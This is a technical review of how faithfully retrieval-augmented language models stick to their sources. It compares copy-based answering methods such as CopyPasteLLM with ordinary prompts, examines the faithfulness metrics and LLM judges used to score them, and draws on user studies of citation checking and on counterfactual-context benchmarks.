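| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "he" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | The word refers to nothing, or to something unclear | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | Text joins up with the wrong neighbor | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A "but" or similar link has lost the text it needs | 10.7% |
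| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression | 4.9% |

One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave thousands of pounds of trash. "That's why" an Indian army team plans to climb up and collect some of it. A system copied the sentence about failed climbs and the sentence beginning "That's why", but left out the part about trash in between, so its summary gives the failed climbs as the reason for the army's trip. Another system cut sentences into smaller pieces and produced a summary in which more than 200 climbers seem to have died cleaning up trash, when they had actually died trying to climb the mountain.

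Only two of the problems counted in the 30.3%, incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse, make a summary say something the article doesn't entail, and together they affect at most 5% of the summaries. The other three leave the text technically supported. Suppose passage [1] continued, "The drop was no larger than with a placebo." An answer that copied only the sentence before it would be fully entailed but would badly mislead a patient. An entailment scorer would pass it, while a human rater following the AIS standard should fail it for omitting important context.

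The choice of sentences made a large difference. Taking the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest problems, probably because they were written to be read together. Picking the sentences closest to a human summary, which often came from the middle of the article, caused the most. CP-Order also picks sentences from anywhere in the context and may change their order, so it probably has a similar weakness.

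Existing metrics mostly missed these problems. FactCC, DAE and two others had correlations between −0.04 and 0.17 with the number of problem types that annotators found in a summary, and the best metric, BERTScore, reached 0.37. It is understandable that entailment metrics miss problems in text that is technically entailed, but less so that they miss incorrect coreference, where the correlations for FactCC and DAE were both close to zero. FactCC checks each sentence separately, and each sentence in these summaries is copied exactly from the source.

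Zhang, Wan and Bansal therefore built ExtEval, which adds up the results of four checks. One uses a coreference model to find words that refer to different things in the summary and the article. Another looks for a pronoun or a phrase like "the team" with nothing before it to refer to. A third flags words such as "but" when the neighboring sentence is missing. The last compares the emotional tone of the summary with that of the article.

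ExtEval's correlation with the human labels was 0.54, a clear improvement, though its checks closely follow the categories the annotators used. It flagged incorrect coreferences 32 times and was right 28 times, but it missed more than half of the real ones. Most of its checks also assume that the text consists of whole extracts, so it isn't designed for answers from CopyPasteLLM, which mix copied phrases with new wording.

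### How often do scorers agree with people?

How well metrics judge citations depends largely on how clear-cut the cases are. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested seven metrics on 12,681 statement-citation pairs that people had labeled as full, partial or no support. The numbers below are ROC-AUC scores, the chance that a metric scores the better-supported of two random pairs higher. Guessing would give 50%.

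| Metric | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 92.7% | 82.3% | 74.2% |
| AlignScore | 91.0% | 81.4% | 70.5% |
| BERTScore | 91.9% | 75.9% | 79.9% |

AutoAIS here is the entailment model that ALCE uses. BERTScore only measures how similar two texts are, yet it was almost as good at distinguishing full support from no support. Many of those cases may be easy because an irrelevant page has little in common with the statement. A statement with one wrong detail is more like a case of partial support, where the scores are lower.

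*AttributionBench* (2024) tested whether models could judge, yes or no, if sources support a statement. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") of about 80%. Both tests used models that are now old.

Newer verifiers do better, but part of the remaining disagreement comes from problems with the labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabeled and 9.1% ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. The claim "Rash was common" would also be ambiguous.

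Removing the ambiguous examples and correcting the wrong labels changed the rankings. A MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters fell from second of nine to fifth, behind several larger general-purpose models. The cleaning may have favored those models a little, because people re-examined a label only when at least one of four language models had disagreed with it. A wrong label that all four accepted would have remained. On the cleaned data, OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples had the best macro-F1, 88.7%, compared with 81.2% for MiniCheck. MiniCheck was weakest on statements that require combining several facts.

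*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) puts ambiguous cases in a separate category instead of removing them. General-purpose language models without special training did best on its summaries, but they still struggled with statements that can be checked only with outside knowledge.

Neither result settles whether the scores can be trusted on copied text. Seo and colleagues filtered out statements that closely matched the source because they considered them trivial to check. Checking is usually trivial when a whole sentence is copied, but a long copied fragment with a wrong ending could match the source just as closely.

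Godbole and Jia (2025) provide the most direct test in *Verify with Caution*, which kept such statements. They ran five verifiers, including GPT-4-turbo and three MiniCheck models, and grouped the statements by the share of their word pairs that also appear in the source. In summarization and long-form question answering, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported statements in the high-overlap group. They also wrongly rejected supported statements more often when those statements shared few word pairs with the source.

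Both errors favor copying. Suppose two systems each get 10% of their sentences wrong, one by copying and one by rewording. The scorer catches half of the errors in the copied text and wrongly flags 5% of its good sentences. In the reworded text, it catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 15% of the good sentences. (Only the "half" comes from Godbole and Jia, and the other rates are invented.) The scorer would then report

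$$0.10 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

of the copying system's sentences as unsupported, and

$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 21.5\%$$

of the other's. Copying would appear to cut hallucination by more than half when it had made no difference at all.

Average accuracy can hide this sort of problem. GPT-4-turbo and the largest MiniCheck model had nearly the same balanced accuracy, about 76% and 77%. But on 5 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the statements that at least one of them flagged. Godbole and Jia recommend checking a verifier against human labels in each new domain before relying on it.

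Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found a cruder weakness in several metrics, including AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" to a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting an error. Adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary could also raise its score as much as correcting it. For AlignScore, this is partly because the metric averages sentence scores, so a copied sentence raises the average even though the fabrication remains.

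GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, made this error much less often, but its scores depended partly on what it had learned in training. When the source agreed with common knowledge, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the source was counterfactual and the unsupported summary was true, the rate rose to 3.1%. That is still low, but tests with counterfactual contexts consist entirely of such cases.

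LLM judges have since become common for checking citations. Onweller and colleagues calibrated theirs by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. This is sensible, but a sample that small gives only a rough estimate. If people agreed with 45 of 50 judgments, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. Today's judges are stronger than GPT-4-turbo and probably miss fewer errors in copied text, but a high average score wouldn't show that.

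### Does copying deserve its higher scores?

Overlap is a useful clue to faithfulness partly because copying really does prevent errors. A system that extracts whole sentences can't put a wrong name or number inside one. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite earlier findings that about 30% of rewritten summaries of the same kind of news article were not entailed by it, compared with the 5% at most in their extracts. The human ratings from Ladhak and colleagues point the same way. (Their comparison isn't perfectly clean, since headlines that share few words with an article may themselves contain unsupported details, and a model trained on them could learn to add more.)

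A scorer that relies on overlap with the source will often identify the more faithful of two very different systems. It becomes unreliable when both answers are mostly copied, or when one is an accurate paraphrase. A correlation between copying and scores can't show how much of an improvement is real, because it would appear whether copying makes answers more faithful or the scorer just rewards overlap.

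Minimal pairs can separate faithfulness from copying by keeping the wording almost constant while changing whether the text is faithful. For *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), people introduced a single error into each of 889 news summaries. One edit changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million, taking the 250 from the article's figure for the weight in kilograms. Metrics had ROC-AUC scores of 50% to 70% on these summaries, compared with 70% to 84% on older benchmarks. They had particular trouble with errors built from information in the source, the kind a copy-based method is most likely to make.

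The reverse experiment keeps the facts and changes the wording. When Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 paraphrase or simplify summaries, some metrics' scores changed more than they did after a factual correction. If those metrics measured only support, their scores would barely have changed. GPT-4 may have introduced occasional errors, though Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare.

A metric can also be trained not to use overlap. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto gave their metric a second task, predicting copy density, and reversed the training signal from that task so that the metric's internal representation became less useful for predicting copy density. Among the faithful systems that copied little, it ranked 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 38% for DAE. Across all pairs, it ranked 85% correctly, compared with 80%. If overlap were purely a reliable sign of faithfulness, a metric trained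 to ignore it should have done worse than DAE.

The most informative test for copy-based answers would combine human ratings with minimal pairs. Raters would judge answers from each method without knowing which method produced them. Each answer would also appear in a second version with one flaw, either a bad join between copied passages or a missing qualification. A scorer that gave both versions the same score would be measuring copying rather than faithfulness.

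## Which approach hallucinates less, and what does the reader lose?

Long and colleagues noticed in RAGTruth that models which copied more also hallucinated less, but a comparison of six models can't separate the effect of copying from that of general model quality. To test whether copying itself helps, they used prompts to make the same model copy more or less.

### Five prompts on four models

They compared the attribution and citation prompts with their three copying prompts. CP-Order arranges copied sentences, CP-Link joins copied sentences with short transitions, and CP-Refine revises a draft until nearly all of its words match the context. The models ranged from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the questions came from RAGTruth, FaithEval and PubMedQA. The faithfulness scores below are averages of AlignScore and MiniCheck over the three datasets, out of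 100:

| Prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 77.6 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| Citation | 60.5 | 77.4 | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| CP-Link | 89.3 | 82.0 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| CP-Order | 87.7 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
| CP-Refine | 87.3 | 88.7 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

All three copying prompts scored higher than both ordinary prompts on every model. Long and colleagues report that CP-Refine improved faithfulness by 10.9% to 19.1% over the better ordinary prompt. These are relative gains, equal to about 9 to 14 points.

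Both scorers may give higher scores to text that overlaps with the source, so part of this gain could come from the scoring. Their results also conflict for CP-Order's answers to RAGTruth questions, although copied sentences should nearly all count as supported. AlignScore gave the three larger models' answers much higher scores than Mistral-7B's, while MiniCheck did the reverse. Less exact copying by Mistral-7B could explain its lower AlignScore results, but not its higher MiniCheck results. If scores vary this much on copied text, CP-Order's lead of up to three points over CP-Refine means very little. The gain over the ordinary prompts is harder to dismiss, because CP-Refine beat both of them on every model and dataset with either scorer.

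### What the LLM judge found

An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, compared the same answers for distortions and false associations. The table gives the average Elo ratings, where a higher number means that the judge found fewer errors:

| Prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1,493 | 1,536 | 1,502 | 1,477 |
| Citation | 1,424 | 1,485 | 1,443 | 1,477 |
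| CP-Link | 1,528 | 1,387 | 1,449 | 1,390 |
| CP-Order | 1,509 | 1,542 | 1,557 | 1,573 |
| CP-Refine | 1,546 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,583 |

It helps to convert the gaps into win rates. On Llama-3.1-8B, CP-Refine had a rating of 1,549.7 and the citation prompt 1,485.3, so the expected score of CP-Refine is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1485.3 - 1549.7)/400}} \approx 0.59$$

It should therefore win about 59% of their comparisons, if a tie counts as half a win. It should win only 52% against the attribution prompt, even though those two prompts' faithfulness scores are 18 points apart. On the other three models, CP-Refine should win 57% to 65% of its comparisons with the attribution prompt.

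One likely reason for the mismatch is that the judge didn't check for fabrications. Copying should help most with fabrications, since a model that reuses the context has less room to add details from parametric knowledge. The judge's ratings may therefore understate the benefit of copying, and the faithfulness scores probably overstate it.

On three of the four models, the citation prompt had a higher faithfulness score than the attribution prompt, but its Elo rating was lower on two of those models and almost exactly tied on the third, DeepSeek-V3. On the fourth, Mistral-7B, it did worse on both measures. Long and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch between faithfulness scores and Elo ratings. Distortions account for much of the difference. On PubMedQA, Llama's distortion rating was 1,530 with the attribution prompt and 1,403 with the citation prompt, so the cited answers should lose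 about two comparisons in three.

Answer length might explain some of this, since counting errors favors short answers. Still, these ratings provide no evidence that asking for citations makes a model more accurate with numbers and dates.

CP-Link did worst on Llama and DeepSeek-V3, despite respectable faithfulness scores. Its main weakness was false association. On the three larger models, it had the lowest false-association rating in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. CP-Order uses the same extraction step but adds no transitions. On Llama, its false-association rating averaged 1,533, compared with 1,355 for CP-Link, so CP-Order should win about 74% of comparisons between the two.

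The transitions are the most likely cause of the hallucinations. In the drug example, putting "As a result" between the sentences on blood pressure and rash would create a false association. Mistral-7B is an exception, since CP-Link had its second-highest rating with that model. Long and colleagues observe that smaller models often failed to write meaningful transitions, and meaningless transitions can't create false associations.

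### Does copying make answers harder to read?

Long and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which describes how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values usually mean more natural text. The probabilities here came from GPT-2, a model from 2019:

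| Prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 26.8 | 134.8 | 115.6 | 42.6 |
| Citation | 18.8 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 31.3 |
| CP-Link | 52.8 | 20.5 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| CP-Order | 47.3 | 29.2 | 34.7 | 40.3 |
| CP-Refine | 21.0 | 21.1 | 22.7 | 26.1 |

CP-Refine has the lowest or second-lowest perplexity on every model, so by this measure a mostly copied answer can be as fluent as an ordinary one. CP-Order always has higher perplexity than CP-Refine, as one would expect from a list of sentences that weren't written to go together. Long and colleagues say that CP-Link is even less fluent than CP-Order, but their figures show this only for Mistral-7B.

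The attribution prompt's average perplexity of 134.8 on Llama shows how misleading the metric can be. Llama's perplexity with that prompt was 26.2 on RAGTruth and 47.4 on PubMedQA, so it must have been about 331 on FaithEval to produce that average. This is probably because many of its FaithEval answers were only a few words long, not because its English was worse. "9 mmHg at 12 weeks" is a readable answer to a question about blood pressure, but GPT-2 scores it without the question and so has little context to predict it from.

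Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the reader got an answer. Long and colleagues checked relevance by turning the question and the answer into vectors and measuring their similarity. Among the copying prompts, CP-Refine produced the most relevant answers by this measure. But a list of trial results would score as very similar to the question "Does Drug A work, and is it safe?" even if it didn't contain a yes or a no.

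No human readers rated the answers in this experiment, and the models date from 2023 to early 2025. *BLooP* (2026) did use human raters to test a related method, which changes decoding so that a model is more likely to produce pairs of adjacent words from the source. Llama-3.1-8B summarized 50 articles with and without the change. Annotators found the summaries with more source wording more faithful, with no significant difference in readability or informativeness. The test was small and covered summaries rather than answers, but it used human raters and the same model for both versions. The result makes it more likely that copying does reduce hallucination, though probably by less than the faithfulness scores imply.

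### From quotation to free writing

For the costs to readers, the most detailed evidence comes from Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. They defined five degrees of distance between an answer and its sources:

- An extractive answer is a list of passages, like a page of search results.
- A quoted answer joins exact quotations with as few other words as possible.
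- A paraphrased answer gives the same information as the quotations in different words.
- An entailed answer may leave information out and draw conclusions, but everything in it must follow from the quotations.
- An abstractive answer may also add information that the quotations don't contain.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers and then rewrote each one in the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive styles, so all four versions started from the same evidence. Worledge and colleagues also tested two systems that worked differently. In one, GPT-4 answered without documents and a Google tool then looked for citations. The other was Google's Gemini as it was in August and September 2024.

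The 480 questions were of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and requests for medical advice. Thirty-one annotators rated fluency and usefulness and were timed as they checked whether the citations supported each sentence.

The paper's main finding is that as answers move away from their sources, perceived usefulness rises by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences falls by as much as 50%, and checking takes up to three times as long. The 200% figure is a little odd, because annotators rated usefulness from 1 to 3, and an average on that scale can triple only if every answer goes from the lowest rating to the highest. The figure presumably comes from rescaled ratings, so it's safer to read it simply as a large increase.

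These figures also come from the extremes. The less favorable end is GPT-4 with citations added afterwards, which differs from the quoted answers in much more than wording. The table below separates it from the versions that share their evidence. The last column follows from the annotators' counts of sentences without full support:

| Version | Average length in words | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences that their citations fully support |
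|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4, cited afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17% |

Support is only about five percentage points lower for entailed answers than for quoted ones. Even the abstractive version, where the prompt asked GPT-4 to add information, loses much less support than the two lowest-scoring systems. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from finding citations after the answer is written, or from not citing at all. Gemini gave no citation for 84% of the sentences that lacked full support.

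The types of error also changed. Only 3 of 1,383 citations in quoted answers failed to support any part of their sentence, and in all three the quotation was out of context. In one, a user asked about the right to property in India's constitution, and the answer quoted a statement that it is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The statement came from a multiple-choice exam question, where it was one of the statements students had to judge. In the entailed answers, 23 of 998 citations failed, most often because the source was more general than the sentence.

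### What quoted answers leave out

Annotators rated between 19% and 31% of the quoted answers below the top score for usefulness, depending on the kind of question. Worledge and colleagues found that the reasons also varied by kind of question. Among the lower-rated answers, 80% of those to medical questions were too wordy, and 72% of those to the third-grader questions were in an unsuitable style. For example, an explanation of the Episcopal Church quoted a source that used "synodical" and "bicameral".

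When a question required combining facts, 53% of the disappointing answers gave the facts but no conclusion. One user asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer identified an Argentine director and a British one in four separate quotations, but didn't say that their countries were different. The entailed version began with "No" and explained why in one sentence. When a quoted answer missed the top rating for usefulness, the entailed version received that rating 90% of the time and the paraphrased version 65%.

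The drug question from the first section has the same difficulty. An entailed answer could at least explain that the passages don't settle whether Drug A is safe, but a copied answer couldn't, because the context has no such sentence to copy.

However, usefulness here means how useful annotators found the answer, and many of them couldn't have judged whether it was correct. They might find a confident answer with invented details very useful. Annotators found Gemini's answers about as useful as the entailed ones, although its citations fully supported only about one sentence in six.

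### How long does checking take?

Worledge and colleagues' annotators needed over 40% more time to check a sentence when it reworded a quotation than when it quoted directly. The trend also appeared among fully supported sentences, so checking took longer not only because errors are slower to judge. The results for whole answers were noisier, but entailed answers took at least as long to check as quoted ones despite being about 40% shorter.

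This result may not apply to copy-based methods, because the time saved may depend more on the quotation marks than on the copying. In the quoted answers, 82% of the words were quotations, and CopyPasteLLM copies a similar share. But the quoted answers had quotation marks and citations, and annotators were told they could trust every quotation to be exact, so they only had to check that it wasn't out of context. Someone reading an answer from CP-Refine or CopyPasteLLM can't see which words are copied and has to search for them.

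A developer can also let the model write freely and attach an exact quotation to each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether 14 models could do this well enough for a clinician to check a claim on the spot. They asked 222 artificial questions about four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each claim had to pass two tests. A program checked that its quotation appeared in the source, allowing for small differences in formatting and for ellipses, and an LLM judge then decided whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. These are the results for six of the models, as shares of all their claims:

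| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most of these models now have more trouble choosing a quotation that supports the whole claim than quoting it exactly. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but the recommendation it quoted included only the dose, not the 12 weeks.

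A detail missing from the quotation may still be in the guideline. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the guideline sections that each model had read, and it found the missing evidence for most of the incomplete claims. So Claude Opus 5 probably hallucinated far less than its 37.1% suggests, but its readers would still have to open the guideline to check most claims. Long sentences explain only part of the problem, since both Claude models in that comparison did worse than GPT-5.4 even on claims of similar length. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked for quotations that supported every point, but a gap remained.

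The judge's labels agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 70 claims (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But both people were authors of the paper, and the same language model judged the claims and searched for the missing evidence, so the last column is less certain than the first.

### Do readers check at all?

All of this assumes that readers look at the evidence, but participants in the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) mostly didn't. On every system, they hovered over or clicked fewer than 25% of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high, even for systems whose references were less accurate.

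Citations can also increase trust just by being present. Participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations lowered trust, but a slightly wrong claim that cites the right document would be much harder to notice.

When people do check, the form of the evidence matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge details that an AI system had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the details were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had another AI's explanation of the answer.

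The last column in the table below isn't in the paper but follows from its averages. If *a* is the share of answers that people accepted and *c* the share that they judged correctly, the share of wrong answers that they accepted is

$$f = \frac{a - c + 0.3}{0.6}$$

because people who accept a wrong answer raise *a* and lower *c*, while accepting a right answer raises both equally.

| Evidence | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
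|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The three groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people with an AI explanation, who were the fastest, accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People with the exact paragraphs saved over a quarter of the time and still caught most errors. But they rejected more correct answers than the group with the full article.

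This favors showing readers the original words, at least for simple facts. For answers that combined or summarized information, people given the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over people given three paragraphs wasn't statistically significant. Irons and colleagues recruited members of the public with no stake in the result, and a lawyer or doctor might be more careful.

Marking the evidence can also save time. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading problems, and those who saw the supporting facts highlighted took nearly 25% less time. But speed is a poor goal by itself, since readers in the other experiment were fastest with the AI explanations.

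More detailed evidence doesn't always change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers worked with AI answers about scientific papers, using either ordinary citations or an interface that matched each claim with its evidence. They trusted the answers less with the detailed interface, but edited the text about as much as they did with ordinary citations. They were short of time, and the interface was slow and complicated.

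## What happens when the source is wrong, incomplete or contradicts the model?

Most readers don't open the sources, so they depend on how the model handles a bad one. Ordinary questions are a poor test of this because, when the passage agrees with what the model learned in training, a right answer could have come from either. Researchers therefore alter the passage to contradict what the model learned.

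Zhou and colleagues replaced Lady Gaga with Bosco in a passage about the Super Bowl. Two later benchmarks, FaithEval and ConFiQA, apply the same idea to thousands of questions, and most of the evidence on CopyPasteLLM comes from them.

### Magnetic wood and an American Bobby Moore

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) contains about 4,900 questions in three parts. The counterfactual part has 1,000 multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, each paired with several paragraphs of invented evidence that GPT-4o wrote for a wrong option. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The answer scored as correct is magnetism, because the accompanying text says that wood is magnetic and cites centuries of observations and the habits of early Scandinavian shipbuilders.

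In the unanswerable part, the context is relevant but lacks the answer, so the right response is "unknown". For example, one question is whether more people in Dallas carpooled or took transit in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015. In the inconsistent part, two documents support different answers, such as two names for the tiger in *Life of Pi*, and the right response is "conflict".

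GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly without any passage. When given the false passages, it chose the option they supported only 47.5% of the time, although people scored 95% on a sample. Phi-3-mini, which has just 3.8 billion parameters, scored highest of the 18 models at 75.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9%, so strong models didn't always do badly.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built ConFiQA for *Context-DPO* using facts about well-known subjects from Wikidata, a public database. They had a GPT-4 model write descriptions containing those facts, then swapped in false names. ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions each. In the QA set, the answer depends on one altered fact. In the MR set, it depends on a chain of two to four facts, one of which is altered. In the MC set, every fact in the chain is altered.

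An item from the third set asks for the head of state of the country where Bobby Moore, the English footballer, holds citizenship. In the context, Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. "Željko Komšić" counts as a faithful answer, while Bi and colleagues call "Charles III" a stubborn one. GPT-4o gave the context's answer to 12.1% of the questions in the first set and 1.6% in the third. The much weaker Llama-2-7B did so for 61.5% and 38.8%.

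The scoring rule may account for some of that gap. An answer counts as faithful only if it neither mentions the original answer nor denies the new one. A model that replied "The passage gives Komšić, but the head of state is really Charles III" would be marked as stubborn, even though many readers would prefer that reply to one that gave either name alone. If GPT-4o corrected the passages more openly than Llama-2-7B, the rule would have lowered its score.

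These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### CopyPasteLLM against its rivals

Long and colleagues tested CopyPasteLLM on both benchmarks in two ways. For accuracy, the model receives the answer options and must output a single letter. For the hit rate, it reasons step by step in its own words, and the answer counts as a hit if it contains the expected text.

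The rivals include the attribution prompt, CoCoLex (which raises the probability of copying as the model writes) and three training methods. Context-DPO trains a model on ConFiQA pairs in which the preferred answer follows the false passage and the rejected one follows reality. Canoe uses reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, and ParamMute suppresses parts of the network that supply parametric knowledge. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with an asterisk where a method had trained on the same benchmark questions:

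| Method | FaithEval accuracy | FaithEval hit rate | ConFiQA accuracy: QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution prompt | 67.1 | 34.2 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 37.3 |
| CoCoLex | 69.2 | 17.9 | 48.5 | 53.9 | 36.1 |
| Canoe | 71.4 | 34.0 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| ParamMute | 68.5 | 22.5 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Context-DPO | 80.2 | 36.7 | 88.9* | 88.4* | 92.1* |
| CopyPasteLLM | 92.8 | 37.2 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.8 |

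CopyPasteLLM is 12.6 points more accurate on FaithEval than the best rival, Context-DPO. On Mistral-7B its lead is 12.2 points. Long and colleagues report their largest gain, 24.5 points, on Llama-3.1-8B, but it is less impressive than it looks because they compared CopyPasteLLM only with the attribution prompt and CoCoLex on that model.

CopyPasteLLM was also trained on questions similar to those in its test. Of its 365 training questions, 241 came from the counterfactual part of FaithEval, and Long and colleagues tested it on the other 759. No test question appeared in training, but about two thirds of the training questions had the same format and the same kind of invented evidence, with the false option as the preferred answer. Context-DPO had a similar advantage on ConFiQA, where it beats CopyPasteLLM on all three sets when both use Llama-3-8B. Their scores there are nearly equal when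 both use Mistral-7B.

The fairest comparison is probably between CopyPasteLLM and the other methods not trained on ConFiQA. CopyPasteLLM beats the best of these, ParamMute, by 5 to 9 points with far less training data. That is a real gain, but well below 24.5 points.

On FaithEval, CopyPasteLLM's lead over Context-DPO shrinks to half a point when measured by hit rate. Hit rates are low for every method because the expected answers are long and the wording has to match, so this measure may be too coarse to distinguish the methods. But the large lead appears only when the model has to pick a letter, and a single letter contains no copied text, so copying while answering did not produce the lead. The training seems to have changed which source the model relies on.

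Long and colleagues also compare the 92.8% with GPT-4o's 47.5%. This comparison mostly shows how strongly GPT-4o resists false scientific claims, since GPT-4o had no training on such questions and even an ordinary Llama-3-8B scored 66.5% when Ming and colleagues tested it.

Trusting the context more also helped when the context was accurate. CopyPasteLLM raised average accuracy across the three base models from 90.3% to 95.7% on unaltered ConFiQA passages and 20,000 PubMedQA questions it hadn't seen. Nearly all the gain came from questions that require a chain of facts.

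### How much of the gain comes from copying?

To find out which parts of the training method mattered, Long and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B with some parts removed and tested each version on ConFiQA with eight random seeds.

One version left out the copy-based answers and built the training pairs from ordinary answers that had passed the filters, and accuracy fell on all three sets. Another version kept the copied text but didn't append the right and wrong conclusions. Its accuracy dropped much further, often close to that of the untrained model. On the first set, its reasoning still included the right name fairly often, but its final answer did not.

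The model therefore learned little about what to answer from copied text without a conclusion. The effect of copying itself is harder to isolate. In the published recipe, the program appends wrong conclusions only to copy-based answers. Unless Long and colleagues changed that step, removing the copy-based answers also removed every pair that contrasts a right conclusion with a wrong one, which could explain some of the first version's loss.

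CoCoLex is further evidence that an output can copy long stretches of the context exactly and still not include the answer. With Llama-3-8B, 98.9% of its tokens were copied, but its hit rate on FaithEval was only 17.9%, about half that of the attribution prompt. It did better with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where its hit rates of 35.4% and 36.2% were slightly above the attribution prompt's 32.0% on both. The evidence against CoCoLex is stronger on ConFiQA, where its hit rates were well below the prompt's on all three models.

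### When the evidence is unclear

An altered passage is at least definite. In PubMedQA, the evidence sometimes isn't, and the experts who labeled the questions recorded whether they agreed at once or had to negotiate. Long and colleagues compared the attribution prompt with CopyPasteLLM on both groups:

| Model | Experts agreed: prompt | CopyPasteLLM | Experts negotiated: prompt | CopyPasteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
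| Llama-3-8B | 75.5% | 86.9% | 48.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 84.6% | 46.4% | 44.9% |

The gain is 8 to 11 points where the evidence was clear. Where the experts had disagreed, it is only about 2 points on one model, and there is a small loss on the other. Long and colleagues explain that an ambiguous abstract may contain no phrase that settles a question such as whether Drug A is safe, which leaves nothing useful to copy.

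### When the evidence is missing

CopyPasteLLM's design assumes that the context contains the answer, which Long and colleagues list as a limitation. Search results often don't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient for a question if a plausible answer exists given the information in the context. By this definition, 55.4% of the questions they sampled from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that require combining facts, had insufficient context.

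A passage can be relevant to a question but insufficient to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient, while one about mistyped addresses and deleted pages is on topic but doesn't answer the question.

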